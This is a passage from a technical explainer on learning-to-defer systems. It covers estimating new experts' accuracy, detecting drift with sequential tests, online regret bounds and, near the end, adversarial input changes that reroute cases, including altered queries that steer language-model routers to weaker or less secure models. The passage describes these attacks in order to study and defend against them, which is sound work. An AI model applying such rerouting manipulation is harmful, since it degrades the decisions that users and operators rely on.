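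The advantage was less reliable when Tailor and colleagues limited the share of cases the system could defer. Under this limit, the encoder matched the average-expert system on traffic signs and skin lesions only at p = 0.1. The test also mixes familiar and new experts in equal numbers, so its accuracy figures don't measure performance with new experts alone.

In another test on CIFAR-10, Tailor and colleagues withheld the context set from the encoder, which had always received one in training. Coverage rose to nearly 99%, meaning the system rarely deferred. They consider this safe, since the system has no information about the expert. In the running example, the system would lose the three points that deferral adds. The method doesn't guarantee this response either, and they suggest keeping a separate average-expert system for people without a context set.

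### Describing a person by accuracy per class

A simpler description is one number per class, the share of cases of that class that the person gets right. If the expert's accuracy depends only on the right answer, the formula from the section on locating changes becomes

a_e(x) = Σ P(y | x) · s_e(y), summed over the possible right answers y,

where s_e(y) is the expert's accuracy on class y. Suppose a model gives a skin lesion a 60% chance of being a melanoma and a 40% chance of being a harmless mole, and the doctor recognises 90% of melanomas and 50% of moles. The doctor's chance of being right is 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.50 = 74%, so the system should defer. For another doctor, only the two accuracies change.

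Expert-agnostic learning to defer (EA-L2D), published by Zhang and colleagues in 2025, builds on this idea by estimating an expert's skill in each class from the context set. On six image datasets with very diverse experts, it improved on the next best method by 1 to 16% for experts seen in training and by 4 to 28% for new ones.

*Identity-Free Deferral For Unseen Experts*, the 2026 revision by Strong, Saha and colleagues, identifies a weakness in the earlier encoders, which receive the information about each class in a fixed position. If all the training experts worth consulting happened to be good at melanomas, the network can learn to defer whenever the number in the melanoma position is high. It may then fail to defer to a newcomer who is excellent at a different lesion, even though the reason for deferring is the same.

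Strong and colleagues remove the class names from the deferral rule's input. Their system uses the context set to estimate the expert's skill in each class and the uncertainty of each estimate. For a new case, the rule receives a few numbers defined by their roles, such as the model's confidence in its first choice and the expert's estimated skill at that class. A rule such as "defer if the model is 40% sure and the expert is good at the class the model suggests" then works for every class. They prove that consistently renaming the classes never changes the decision, and that the usual encoders lack this property.

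The deferral rule is trained using only the context sets, so experts don't have to answer all the other training cases. In tests on medical images and on ImageNet-16H, which has answers from real annotators, the method improved results for new experts, including those unlike the training population.

The CIFAR-100 test with attention shows a limit of accuracy per class. At p = 0.1, the simulated experts were right on about 66% of a broad class they partly knew, because they were perfect on three of its five subclasses and nearly guessing on the other two. The system can't work out from the 66% alone which pictures to defer. Radiologists who are good at large tumours and poor at small ones would pose the same problem if the classes distinguished tumours only by type.

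*Identity-Free Deferral* still trains a deferral rule on a group of experts. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) avoids this training. It uses conformal prediction to find the labels that remain plausible for a case and, if the case is ambiguous, sends it to the expert who is best at telling those labels apart. A new expert only needs to be assessed on a small set of cases. Where training data were scarce, the method matched or outperformed trained deferral rules with up to 91.3% fewer expert answers. It can't use an expert who hasn't been assessed, a problem the paper leaves to future work.

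### What the guarantee becomes

When the expert is drawn from a population, the combined error is an average over people, so the consistency theorem no longer guarantees a good split of cases between the model and whichever expert is on duty.

It also assumes that the description identifies the expert, but many different people could have produced the same context set of 50 past answers. Even after perfect training on unlimited data, the most accurate estimate the system can make is the average of a_e(x) over those people, weighted by how likely each is to be the one on duty. Tailor and colleagues' optimal rule uses a_e(x) itself, so it would be at least as accurate.

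A system's average accuracy can be good even if it performs very badly with some experts. Suppose one expert in twenty is right on only 30% of hard cases, but the system defers to that person as it does to everyone else. If the model would be right on 70% of hard cases, deferring lowers accuracy on that person's hard cases by 40 points. If hard cases make up 20% of all cases, this lowers average accuracy across all experts by only 0.20 × 0.05 × 40 = 0.4 points.

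The guarantee doesn't cover a person from outside the population, such as a doctor trained under a different diagnostic standard. Knowing what the population contains is also hard, because thousands of answers from ten experts are still a sample of ten people. A newcomer from the same population has a 1 in 11 chance of being less accurate than all ten, ignoring ties, and the training data contain no example of someone that inaccurate. This may be why Mao and colleagues list unseen experts among the extensions of their guarantees still to be worked out.

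Experts who change after giving their sample are not covered either, because the context set describes them as they were when they answered it. A radiologist may complete it at eight in the morning, when rested, but receive the deferred cases at four in the afternoon, when tired. Tailor and colleagues name handling experts who change after training as the natural next step, and the methods of Mou and colleagues for drift and Zhang and colleagues for fatigue address this problem. A system that updates itself during use, as in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, can also handle experts joining and leaving the pool.

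### How many answers a newcomer has to give

Without any assumption about the population, Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of checked answers needed. Let â be the share of n independent answers that are right and a the person's true accuracy on cases of that kind. Then

P( |â − a| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²).

Setting the right side to 0.05 and solving for n gives n ≥ ln(40) / (2ε²). For an error of at most 10 points with 95% confidence, n must be at least 184.4, so 185 answers are enough. Halving the error to 5 points takes about four times as many, or 738.

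These numbers are conservative because they hold for any true accuracy. If someone is right about 85% of the time, then by the usual normal approximation only 49 answers are enough to estimate their accuracy to within 10 percentage points, and 196 to within 5.

Estimating each class separately requires many more answers. For all K estimates to be within ε at once with 95% confidence, ln(40K) replaces ln(40). With ε at 10 points, that means 282 answers for each of the seven skin lesion classes, or 1,974 in total, and 373 for each of the 43 traffic sign classes, or 16,039 in total.

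The context sets in the experiments are far smaller. By Hoeffding's inequality, 140 answers determine a person's overall accuracy to within 11.5 points, but 20 answers on one type of lesion determine accuracy on that type only to within 30 points. With 50 answers on traffic signs, about 13 of the 43 signs would not appear, even if all signs were equally common.

Such small sets can still work because the system has learned from earlier experts how experts usually perform. In the traffic sign test, each expert is either perfect on a sign or nearly guessing, so one or two answers largely show which. Differences between real doctors are rarely so clear.

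The simplest version of such a learned prior adds a fixed number of imaginary answers to the newcomer's real ones. Suppose past experts averaged 85% on hard cases, with a standard deviation of about 8 points. The prior is then equivalent to 20 imaginary answers, 17 of them right. If a newcomer answers 20 real hard cases, their estimated accuracy is (17 + number right) / 40. For newcomers from the same population as the past experts, this estimate has a typical error of 5.5 points, compared with 7.8 when only the real answers are used. Achieving the same improvement without the prior would take another 20 real answers.

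The same prior does harm when the newcomer is unusual, such as someone who is right on only 50% of hard cases. The system defers if its estimate of the newcomer's accuracy reaches the model's 70%. With the prior, that takes at least 11 right answers out of 20, which this person has a 41% chance of getting. Without the prior, it would take 14, and the chance would be only 6%. Mistakenly deferring to this person lowers the service's accuracy by four points for as long as the mistake lasts.

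A service needs fewer answers from a new expert if it collects them only where they affect a decision. Suppose the newcomer matches the old expert's 85% accuracy on hard cases. An estimate of that accuracy that is off by less than 15 points will still be above the model's 70%, and getting one requires 82 hard cases. A random sample would need about 410 cases to include that many, so it is better to select hard ones. If the newcomer's accuracy were 72%, distinguishing it from 70% would take thousands of answers, but the wrong choice would lower overall accuracy by only 0.4 points.

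### Bringing in a new expert

For a service with past cases on record, the calculations above lead to the following procedure.

1. Before the newcomer starts, have them answer past cases with known outcomes, without showing them the model's answers. Take most of the cases from the kinds that the current rule defers. Include some that the model keeps, because the newcomer may be better there than the predecessor.
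2. Spread the cases over the hours of a normal working day, so that the answers don't all come from a rested person.
3. Put aside about half of the answers for testing. Use the rest as the context set, or as the assessment set of a method without training.
4. Compare the newcomer's accuracy on each kind of case with that of the experts used in training. If it lies outside their range, ignore the population guarantee and rely on the newcomer's own record.
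5. On the answers set aside, compare the adapted rule with the old rule and with never deferring. Weight each kind of case by its share in real use, since the sample contains too many hard ones.
6. Defer a kind of case only if the newcomer's accuracy minus the Hoeffding margin is at least the model's accuracy. With 70 right answers out of 82 hard cases, the lower limit is just over 70%, which is enough. Until then, leave those cases to the model or send them to another expert who has already passed.
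7. Once the newcomer is working, check a random sample of the deferred cases, and repeat the test from step 1 after a few months.

Step 6 is stricter than the optimal rule, which only chooses whichever of the two has the better estimate. A service could accept a lower confidence level if wrong deferrals do little harm, especially on cases where the model performs poorly.

Several signs suggest that the adaptation has failed.

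| Sign | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The system almost stops deferring | The context set is missing, or the rule can't interpret it | Use the average-expert rule if the newcomer passes step 6 |
| Another expert's context set gives the same decisions | The rule ignores the description | Retrain with more varied experts |
| Deferred cases go worse than the test predicted | The newcomer has changed, or the cases differ from those in the test | Repeat the test on recent cases |
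| The newcomer does well on average but badly on one kind of deferred case | The description is too coarse | Split the class, or use attention |
| The model fails on cases the predecessor used to take | The classifier relied on the predecessor | Retrain the classifier as well |

Swapping the context sets is an easy test to run because it requires no new answers, but it is informative only if the two experts differ. In the example, a working system should defer the hard cases when given one expert's context set and the easy cases when given the other's.

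## Updating the deferral rule from the feedback it produces

A service can test a new expert before their first shift, but afterwards it learns about them mainly from the cases it defers. The deferral rule therefore determines which data are available to correct it. If the expert in the running example falls to 65% and the service stops deferring, it gets no more of the expert's answers, and the expert can return to 85% without anyone noticing. The recurrent system of Mou and colleagues can also miss an expert's recovery after it stops deferring to them.

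The service gets only partial feedback, because it learns whether the chosen decision-maker was right and nothing about the other one. How much is missing depends on the task. A weather service eventually observes the weather no matter who made the forecast, so it can score its own model every day and lacks only the forecasts of experts it didn't ask. A content moderation service may learn the right answer only when a person looks at the post, so the posts that the model handles give no information about the accuracy of either the model or the person.

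### How long a change stays hidden

Suppose the service handles 100 cases a day, defers the 20 hard ones and checks every deferred answer. To tell an accuracy of p₀ from a new accuracy of p₁, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 90% chance of catching a real change, it needs about

n = [ (1.645 · √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 1.282 · √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁) ]²

checked answers.

| Change in the expert | Checked answers needed | Where they come from | Time | Avoidable errors per day |
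|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall from 85% to 65% | 36 | 20 deferrals a day | Under 2 days | 1 |
| Fall from 85% to 80% | 484 | 20 deferrals a day | 24 days | None |
| Recovery from 65% to 85% | 39 | Random audit of 2% of all cases | 20 days | 3 |

The small fall in accuracy takes weeks to detect, but the delay doesn't harm the routing because an expert at 80% is still better than the model on hard cases. Delay matters most when the expert recovers. Once the expert is back at 85%, a service that has stopped deferring loses three correct answers a day, or nearly 60 before the audit reveals the recovery.

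In this audit, the service sends two random cases a day to the expert, whatever the rule recommends, and later compares the answers with the truth. The 20-day detection time depends on easy cases being as informative as hard ones. If the expert might have recovered on one kind but not the other, only the hard cases count. A 2% audit includes two hard cases every five days, so detection takes over three months. Auditing two hard cases a day brings the time back to 20 days with the same amount of work for the expert.

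A larger audit can reduce total errors. Suppose the service uses the expert's answer on the hard cases it audits. Each audit adds 0.05 errors on average while the expert is 65% accurate and prevents 0.15 after the expert recovers. Auditing ten cases a day instead of two shortens the delay from 20 days to four and prevents about 47 errors, but the extra audits add 0.4 errors for each day the expert stays at 65%. The larger audit is better unless the expert stays at 65% for more than about 117 days.

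Detecting a fall in the expert's accuracy is also easier than showing that the expert is now worse than the model. Distinguishing an expert accuracy of 65% from the model's 70% with the same error rates takes about 745 answers, or 37 days of deferrals. A service that waits for this proof gets one more case wrong each day. After an alarm, it does better to act on its best estimate and keep auditing, because a wrong choice near the threshold adds few errors.

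### Outcomes that arrive late or never

These times exclude any delay in finding out whether the expert was right. If a biopsy result takes 30 days, the 36 answers from the first two days trigger an alarm only on day 32, after about 32 avoidable errors. If a random half of the outcomes never arrives, collecting enough of them takes twice as long.

The problem is worse when the missing outcomes depend on the expert's answer. Suppose half the hard cases have the disease, and the expert's accuracy falls to 65% only because they miss more sick patients. They now recognise 45% of the sick patients and still clear 85% of the healthy ones. If only a positive call leads to a biopsy, then in every 100 hard cases the service learns the true diagnosis of about 22.5 sick patients and 7.5 healthy ones. The expert appears to be right 75% of the time, so the service sees only half of the fall in accuracy.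 It can correct this by following up a random sample of the patients whom the expert cleared.

Old cases with known answers avoid the delay. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) describes such test items as one of the simplest and most powerful ways to measure an annotator. A service can mix them into the expert's queue and keep doing so after it stops deferring. The expert must not recognise them, because an expert who does may take more care than usual.

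Another check does not require knowing the right answers. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) studies monitoring that gives an annotator the same item twice and compares the two labels. If an expert's errors on two-answer cases were random, the labels would agree at a rate of a² + (1 − a)², which falls from 74.5% to 54.5% when accuracy a falls from 85% to 65%. About 46 repeated cases would be enough to detect that drop. But a radiologist who always overlooks the same kind of tumour will give the same wrong label both times, so this check can't detect consistent errors caused by lost knowledge.

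### Testing every day

The 5% in the calculation above applies to one test with a sample size fixed in advance. A service that runs a fresh 5% test every day on an unchanged expert has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm within 30 days. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) ran a common rolling-window test on streams of scores from an AI judge, repeating it at every new observation. The test raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams in which nothing changed.

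*When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) warns that engineers begin to ignore or disable monitors that raise false alarms too often. The detectors it compares look for changes in the inputs, so they would not detect an expert's fatigue.

A sequential test solves the problem by treating evidence as winnings in a bet. The service starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by 0.65/0.85 = 0.76 after each right answer by the expert and by 0.35/0.15 = 2.33 after each wrong one. If the expert is still 85% accurate, the stake stays level on average, and by Ville's inequality the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The service can therefore check the stake after every answer without raising the risk of a false alarm above that limit. If the expert's accuracy has dropped to 65%, the stake reaches 20 after about 27 answers on average.

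But a bet that starts long before the change loses most of its stake while the expert is still healthy. After 30 days, so little is left that a fall to 65% would take another 26 days to detect. The service can instead start a new bet every morning and raise the alarm level for each to 365 × 20 = 7,300, which keeps the chance of any false alarm from a year's bets below 5%. Detection then takes about 76 answers, or just under four days. Being able to check every day roughly doubles the delay compared with the single fixed test.

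*What Changed?* (2026) reports a smaller slowdown for its own betting test, which raised no false alarms but took 20% longer to detect a change. The test's guarantee covers one monitoring period, so a service that restarts monitoring after an alarm has to divide its total allowance for false alarms among the periods. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) identifies the same gap in ADWIN, a popular detector that adjusts its own window size. ADWIN limits false alarms within a window, but not over a stream that keeps growing.

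### When the person checking has changed

A change in whoever decides which answers are right can also trigger an alarm. Li studies this for products built on language models, where a strong AI judge scores a sample of the answers and the judge's provider may update it without notice. He proposes having the current judge regularly rescore a fixed set of anchor items with human labels. The product can't affect these items, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels changes, the judge has changed.

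Two betting tests run side by side, one on the product's scores and one on the anchors. If the anchor test raises an alarm before the other test, or within a set number of observations after it, the method concludes that the judge changed. In 60 runs with an unannounced switch to another judge model, it reached that conclusion every time. With a stricter scoring prompt, it was right in 110 of 120 runs on one dataset and in all 240 on another. The anchor test must raise its alarm quickly, because a changed judge also distorts the scores of a healthy product.

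A deferral service can use anchors to test the senior doctor or AI system that reviews its expert. If the reviewer is human, the service needs many anchors, because a person may remember a case and repeat the earlier verdict.

### Deferring in order to learn

Instead of relying on audits and alarms outside the deferral rule, a system can update the rule itself after every case. But if it simply compares the expert's score with the model's, it can abandon a good expert too early. Suppose a service defers five hard cases to an expert it has no data on, then compares the expert's score with the model's 70%. An expert who is 85% accurate gets three or fewer right about one time in six. The service then stops deferring, so it gets no more answers that could correct its estimate, and it permanently loses the three points of accuracy that deferral would add.

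*To Defer or Not to Defer?* gives an algorithm, KL-PBD, that provably avoids this trap in a related problem where the expert is always right. The system must learn how accurate the model is at each confidence level from deferred cases alone. KL-PBD replaces the average accuracy at each level with a lower confidence limit. When data are scarce, the limit is low, so the system defers and collects more data.

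With K confidence levels and T cases, the algorithm's total regret is at most of order √(K·T), ignoring logarithmic factors. For 21 levels and 100,000 cases, √(K·T) is about 1,450, or 0.014 per case before constants. This growth rate can't be improved in general. In the experiments, a variant that used plain averages had the failure described above. Trusting the model's own confidence worked about as well as KL-PBD on mathematics questions, but on medical questions it had 20 to 65 times the regret of the best version. Even when all 20 sampled answers to a medical question agreed, the larger of the two language models was right only 79% of the time.

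The corresponding caution about an expert is to act on an upper confidence limit for their accuracy, but this can delay the switch away from a weak expert. With the same kind of limit over 10,000 hard cases, an expert whose accuracy stayed at 65% would keep receiving them until the limit fell below 70%, after about 2,000 answers. At 20 answers a day, that would take 100 days and lead to about 100 avoidable errors.

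Early results can also mislead if the system is learning to correct an expert's answers, for instance by subtracting the steady bias of a forecaster who always predicts too high a temperature. The first corrections are poor, so a useful expert can look worse than the alternatives. If the system then stops querying that expert, the correction stops improving. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, allow for the unfinished correction before comparing the choices. They prove total regret of order √T · log T with experts who come and go, if a linear model describes the risk of each choice.

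### Regret in place of consistency

Consistency describes where training ends up with unlimited data from one distribution. A service whose experts keep changing has no such end point, so theorists add up its losses along the way:

total regret = sum over T cases of (loss of the system − loss of the benchmark).

If this sum grows more slowly than T, the average regret per case tends to zero. Cutting that average tenfold takes 100 times as many cases when total regret grows like √T, and 1,000 times as many when it grows like T^(2/3).

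A theorem has to use a benchmark weaker than the best sequence of decisions in hindsight. If the right answers were coin flips, that sequence would be right every time, and any system would keep falling further behind it. The weaker benchmark can keep one rule throughout, or it can change rules using only what was predictable beforehand.

### Online learning to defer with varying experts

*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* uses one fixed rule as its benchmark. The feedback is very sparse. If the system labels a case itself, it learns whether its label was right, but if the label was wrong, it doesn't learn the correct one.

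1. A case arrives, together with the list of experts available at that moment.
2. The system computes a linear score for every possible label and every available expert, and finds the highest.
3. With probability 1 − γ it takes the highest-scoring action. Otherwise it picks one of the available actions at random, which may be a label it believes to be wrong.
4. It observes whether the label or the expert it chose was right, and what the expert cost.
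5. It divides this feedback by the probability of the action it took. An action with a 2% chance counts 50 times when it occurs, so on average the system sees the same loss as if it had tried everything.
6. It moves the weights a small step to lower the surrogate loss, and scales them back if their overall size exceeds a limit B.

The exploration rate γ on case t is the smaller of 1/2 and t^(−1/3), which is 10% at case 1,000 and 4.6% at case 10,000.

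The running service has three actions, two labels and one expert. A random action is right about 62% of the time, 31 points below the optimal 93%. The system would choose at random in about 690 of its first 10,000 cases and make about 217 extra errors. That would lower accuracy by 2.2 points, most of the three points that deferral adds. Few hospitals would agree to random diagnoses anyway. A shadow audit, where the expert answers but the model's answer stands, avoids these errors, but it only works if the right answer later becomes known.

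The rate t^(−1/3) balances two sources of loss. Exploring at a constant rate γ causes up to γ·T errors. Exploring less makes the weighted feedback noisier, and the loss from this noise grows like √(T/γ). Both terms equal T^(2/3) when γ = T^(−1/3).

Consistency reappears as one step of the proof. For a class with no minimizability gap, the paper shows that

average regret ≤ S · Γ( average surrogate regret / S ) + average exploration rate,

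where S lies between 1 and the number of available actions, and Γ is the function from the earlier consistency bounds. The algorithm uses a hinge loss, whose graph consists of straight pieces, and for this loss Γ(u) = u. The softmax loss has a square root there instead. An average surrogate regret that shrinks like T^(−1/3) would then guarantee only T^(−1/6) for the actual errors. At a million cases, that is the difference between 0.01 and 0.1, before constants.

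### The size of the bound

Let N be the number of labels and experts together, and let ρ be the largest length of an input after appending a constant 1 to it. The theorem bounds the expected total regret by a constant times

(B · N^(3/2) · ρ + 1) · T^(2/3).

With five actions, B = 1 and inputs of length at most 1, ρ = √2 and the bracket is 16.8. Without the hidden constants, the bound allows a loss of 0.78 per case at 10,000 cases and 0.17 at a million. Including the constants from the proof makes both figures about 2.7 times larger. The figure for 10,000 cases then exceeds 1, the largest possible loss, so the bound is uninformative at that size.

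B = 1 is also too small for the theorem to apply as intended. With five actions, the ideal scores are 4 for the best action and −1 for each of the others. Producing them from such inputs takes weights of size at least 3.2. The paper shows that B = N is always enough for a single case. With B = 5, the bound is 3.7 per case at 10,000 cases and 0.80 at a million, again ignoring constants. It would fall to three points, the entire benefit of deferral in the running example, after about 19 billion cases.

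The algorithm can perform far better than the bound implies. In the example, the calculated loss from exploration was 2.2 points. But an operator can't use the theorem to promise anything about a service with 100 cases a day.

The paper also proves a faster rate, of order √T, under a condition on the scores. Each label's score is its probability of being right, each available expert's score is one minus their expected cost, and dividing a score by the total gives its share. On every case, the largest share must be at least 1 − 1/√T, which is 99% for 10,000 cases. The running example falls well short of that, with largest shares of 51% on easy cases and 46% on hard ones.

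An expert can never meet this condition. The labels' probabilities already add up to one, so even a perfect, free expert has a share of at most a half. A label can meet it only if it is almost certainly right and every available expert is almost worthless, so the faster rate applies only where there is no reason to defer.

### The Reuters experiment

The main test used 100,000 Reuters news articles, each on one of four topics. Each of three simulated experts always recognised two of the topics and guessed on the others. Each expert was available about 70% of the time at first, and this share then drifted at random. In the hardest version, their knowledge drifted too, so the expert on topics 1 and 2 gradually became the expert on topics 3 and 4.

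The system kept sending articles to experts who were right about them, and its accuracy rose during the drift. It used a different step-size rule and more exploration than the theorem assumes, so the result supports the general approach but doesn't test the bound. The baseline on this dataset was random choice, which is easy to beat. A rule refitted every few thousand articles would have been a more useful baseline.

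A smaller test simulated three experts by adding noise to human labels for CIFAR-10 images, which gave each expert a specialty. Their knowledge and availability stayed fixed. The system reached 65.2% accuracy, compared with 61.5% for a baseline that deferred to a random expert whenever the classifier's confidence was below 50%. The system deferred about 95% of the images, so most of its gain came from choosing the right expert.

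### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorem covers experts who drift only because the input may include the time and anything else that describes their state. The benchmark is one set of linear weights for the whole run. If the input doesn't show when an expert is good, the benchmark can't adjust for it, and the system may also fail to adjust without incurring regret.

Suppose the expert's accuracy on hard cases alternates between 95% one week and 45% the next, and the input records only whether a case is easy or hard. A fixed rule gets 70% of the hard cases right whether it defers them or not. A rule that deferred hard cases only in the expert's good weeks would get 82.5% of them right and raise overall accuracy from 90% to 92.5%. A system that never defers has zero regret against the best fixed rule, but its accuracy stays 2.5 points below that of the rule that changes with the expert.

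The assumption of no minimizability gap is even stricter. One set of weights has to produce the ideal scores on every case, and those scores jump from −1 to N − 1 exactly where the best action changes. This is possible if the input only marks a case as easy or hard. With a continuous feature such as age, a linear score can't jump, so the gap is positive and the bound on the average regret never shrinks to zero.

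The theorem also assumes an oblivious adversary, one that fixes all cases, expert accuracies and availabilities before the system makes its first random choice. It therefore doesn't cover an expert who tires because of the deferrals, as in the work of Zhang and colleagues, or users who change what they submit after seeing a decision. Some guarantees for abstention allow an adversary to inject inputs as the system runs, but they don't cover the expert's mistakes.

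The theorem handles changing availability well. The algorithm leaves absent experts out of both the scores and the loss, so their absence doesn't distort the weights of the others. The benchmark is subject to the same absences. If the running service's expert works on 70% of days, the best possible accuracy is 0.70 × 93% + 0.30 × 90% = 92.1%, and the 0.9-point drop from 93% is unavoidable. A stronger benchmark could have a separate rule for every combination of experts present, but ten experts have 1,024 combinations, and many may occur too rarely to learn from.

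### Tracking experts with a model of how they change

Montreuil, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models*, use a benchmark whose decision can change every round. Their system, L2D-SLDS, either forecasts a number, such as tomorrow's value of a time series, or pays a fee for an expert's forecast. After every round it receives the true value, but the only expert forecast it receives is one it paid for. Before deployment, it has an archive of forecasts from every expert available at the time.

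From the archive, the system learns a switching state-space model, which explains what it can observe by hidden quantities that move over time. Leaving out the features of each case, the model is

shared state: g(t) = A · g(t−1) + noise
private state of expert k: u(t, k) = C · u(t−1, k) + noise
forecast of expert k, relative to a reference = L(k) · g(t) + u(t, k) + noise.

Changes in the shared state affect all the experts together, while the private states let them vary separately. A hidden regime, such as normal or unusual demand, determines A, C and the amount of noise, and can switch at any time.

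This structure lets the system learn about experts it didn't ask. If two experts' forecasts have a correlation of 0.6 given everything else known, seeing one forecast reduces the variance of the other by 0.6² = 36%. The same update applies to an expert who is away, so the system has a current estimate for them when they return.

Before each decision, the system predicts what every choice would cost. For an expert's forecast H and the true value Y, the expected squared error is

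(E[H] − E[Y])² + Var(H) + Var(Y) − 2 · Cov(H, Y).

Suppose the truth and each expert's forecasts have a variance of 1. An expert whose forecasts are right on average but unrelated to the truth has an expected error of 2, which is worse than the system's own best guess, at 1. A second expert's forecasts are off by 0.5 on average but have a covariance of 0.8 with the truth. Their expected error is 0.65, so this expert is worth asking for any fee below 0.35. The system always takes the choice with the lowest predicted cost and never explores at random.

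The benchmark uses the true probabilities given the same information, but not the outcomes, so the coin-flip objection doesn't apply. Montreuil and colleagues prove total regret of order √T against it in two situations. In one, some candidate model is exactly right, and the observed values are enough to compare the costs of all the experts. In the other, the archive is long enough to separate good candidate models from bad ones, and the good ones are within order 1/T of the truth in χ² divergence. Neither rate depends on how often the best expert changes.

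The guarantee depends mainly on the accuracy requirement, which becomes stricter the longer the system runs. If the divergence stays at 0.01, one term of the bound allows a loss of √0.01 in every round, a tenth of the largest possible cost, and nothing guarantees that the system catches up.

On three real time series, L2D-SLDS had lower average costs than eight routers that learn only from the losses of the actions they take.

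| Router | Delhi | Jena | Melbourne |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2D-SLDS | 0.954 | 2.502 | 2.321 |
| Best of the eight others | 0.966 | 2.768 | 2.360 |
| Standard router that never forgets (LinUCB) | 0.966 | 2.814 | 2.394 |
| The same, gradually forgetting old data | 1.127 | 2.899 | 2.382 |
| The same, restarting after an alarm (better of two) | 0.981 | 2.865 | 2.458 |

The advantage is clear on Jena and small elsewhere. On Delhi the system asked an expert in only eight of 472 rounds, so that result is weak evidence of how well it chooses experts. On Jena, adding random exploration to the same fitted model raised the cost to 2.766 or more. Keeping track of absent experts helped only slightly on Jena, where the cost was 2.906, compared with 2.915 when the system reset its estimate on their return.

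All the experts are ridge regressions, which are simple statistical models, trained on earlier parts of the series. Unlike human experts, they don't tire or react to being asked, and the archive contains thousands of their forecasts, which were easy to produce. A hospital rarely has every radiologist's reading of the same scans. It is also unknown whether radiologists' errors are correlated strongly enough for one radiologist's reading to provide information about a colleague.

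### Choosing how to update

| Method | Suitable when | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic refitting | Changes are slow compared with the time between refits | Recent outcomes, with audits of cases the model keeps | Reacts late to sudden changes |
| Exploration | The service learns only about the action it took, and single errors do little harm | Permission to decide some cases at random | Deliberate errors, and bounds too loose for most services |
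| Tracking model | Outcomes are always known and experts change in related ways | An archive of all experts' answers | No useful guarantee if the model is wrong |

For human experts, periodic refitting with a random audit is the best default. It doesn't require a theory of how people change, and the audit collects data that the deferral rule would otherwise keep from being collected.

An alarm can replace some scheduled retuning. *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (2026) tested one on a system that reuses stored answers for questions with similar meanings. The monitor tracked only how often reused answers were correct. It detected the shift that had spoiled the tuning for one brand's customer questions and raised no false alarm for the other brand. The paper proposes retuning after such an alarm instead of at fixed intervals.

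The alarm should prompt a refit, but the refit should not automatically discard earlier data. In the comparison above, both routers that restarted after an alarm did worse on all three series than the one that never discarded data. A restart throws away data that are still valid, and after a false alarm it has no benefit.

In the running service, monthly refits would leave a sudden fall in expert accuracy to 65% uncorrected for 15 days on average, causing about 15 errors. A daily betting test on the deferred answers would reduce this to four or five errors if outcomes arrive promptly. A missed recovery causes three errors a day, compared with one for a missed fall, and can't be detected from the deferred cases. The service should therefore use its first extra hours of expert time to audit hard cases that the model has taken over.

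## Small input changes made by an attacker

An attacker can also make deferral fail by altering inputs slightly, even if the model and the expert remain as accurate as before. The deferral rule is itself a trained network that reads the input, so a small change to the input can send the case to a different decision-maker.

If an attacker reverses every deferral decision in the running example, the expert gets the easy cases and the model gets the hard ones. The system is then right on 0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.70 = 82% of cases instead of 93%. With 1,000 cases a day, the expert also has to handle 800 instead of 200. An attacker who knows who will be wrong on each case can do more damage. With the figures used earlier for hard cases, the model and the expert are both right on only 0.70 × 0.91 = 64% of them, and the attacker can make the system wrong on all the others.

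*Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2025) studies two kinds of attack. In an untargeted attack, the attacker looks for any change that sends the case to a worse decision-maker. In a targeted attack, the attacker steers cases to one chosen decision-maker, such as the weakest expert, or a specialist who earns a fee per case and shares it with the attacker. Routers for language models have the same weakness. According to *RerouteGuard* (2026), altered queries can make a router choose a more expensive, weaker or less secure model.

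### The worst-case deferral loss

Let γ be the largest change the attacker can make, so that the altered input x′ satisfies ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ γ. Let c_j be the loss when decision-maker j answers, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, plus any consultation cost. The worst-case deferral loss at x is then

max over x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ γ of c_{r(x′)},

which is the loss of the worst decision-maker the attacker can reach. Each c_j refers to the original input, because the attack is assumed to change only who answers.

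The defence that Montreuil and colleagues propose, SARD (Smooth Adversarial Regularized Deferral), aims at a larger quantity. It allows a separate change for each decision-maker and adds up the results. With J experts and τ_j for the sum of everyone's losses except j's, this quantity is

Σ_j τ_j · max over x′ of 1{r(x′) ≠ j} + (1 − J) · Σ_j c_j.

If every input within γ leads to the same decision-maker k, the formula gives c_k, as it would without an attacker. If any permitted change leads to a different decision-maker, it gives the sum of all the losses. On a hard case in the example, the average is 0.15 when an attacker cannot alter the deferral and 0.30 + 0.15 = 0.45 when one can. The simpler definition gives at most 0.36, because it counts a case only once when the model and the expert are both wrong.

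With several experts, the sum can greatly exaggerate the danger because it is the same whether the attacker can switch the input to the weakest expert or only to one as good as the right expert. Training therefore also discourages harmless switches.

### How SARD trains the rule

Minimising this quantity directly is NP-hard, so SARD uses a smooth loss. The model and the experts are fixed, and only the deferral rule learns. It gives each decision-maker a score, and the loss on a case is

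Σ_j τ_j · [ −log q_j(x) + ν · max over x′ of ‖Δ_j(x′) − Δ_j(x)‖ ].

Here q_j comes from a softmax over the scores divided by a constant ρ, Δ_j contains the differences between j's score and each other score, and ν is the penalty's weight.

The first term trains the rule to choose between the expert and the model. On a hard case, τ averages 0.30 for the expert and 0.15 for the model, so with ρ = 1 and no penalty, the expert's ideal score exceeds the model's by log(0.30/0.15) = 0.69. The second term penalises how far the score differences move when the input changes slightly. If no permitted change moves the 0.69 difference by more than 0.5, the case still goes to the expert. A change that reduces it by 0.8 sends the case to the model.

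A rule that gave every input the same scores would have no penalty, but it would send every case to the same place. Reducing the penalty can therefore make the rule worse at telling easy cases from hard ones, which probably explains why SARD loses accuracy on unaltered inputs.

### What the consistency bound covers

Montreuil and colleagues prove a bound for an idealised version of the loss, which replaces the penalty with a required lead of ρ over the whole neighbourhood of x. Leaving aside the model's own shortfall, the bound has the form

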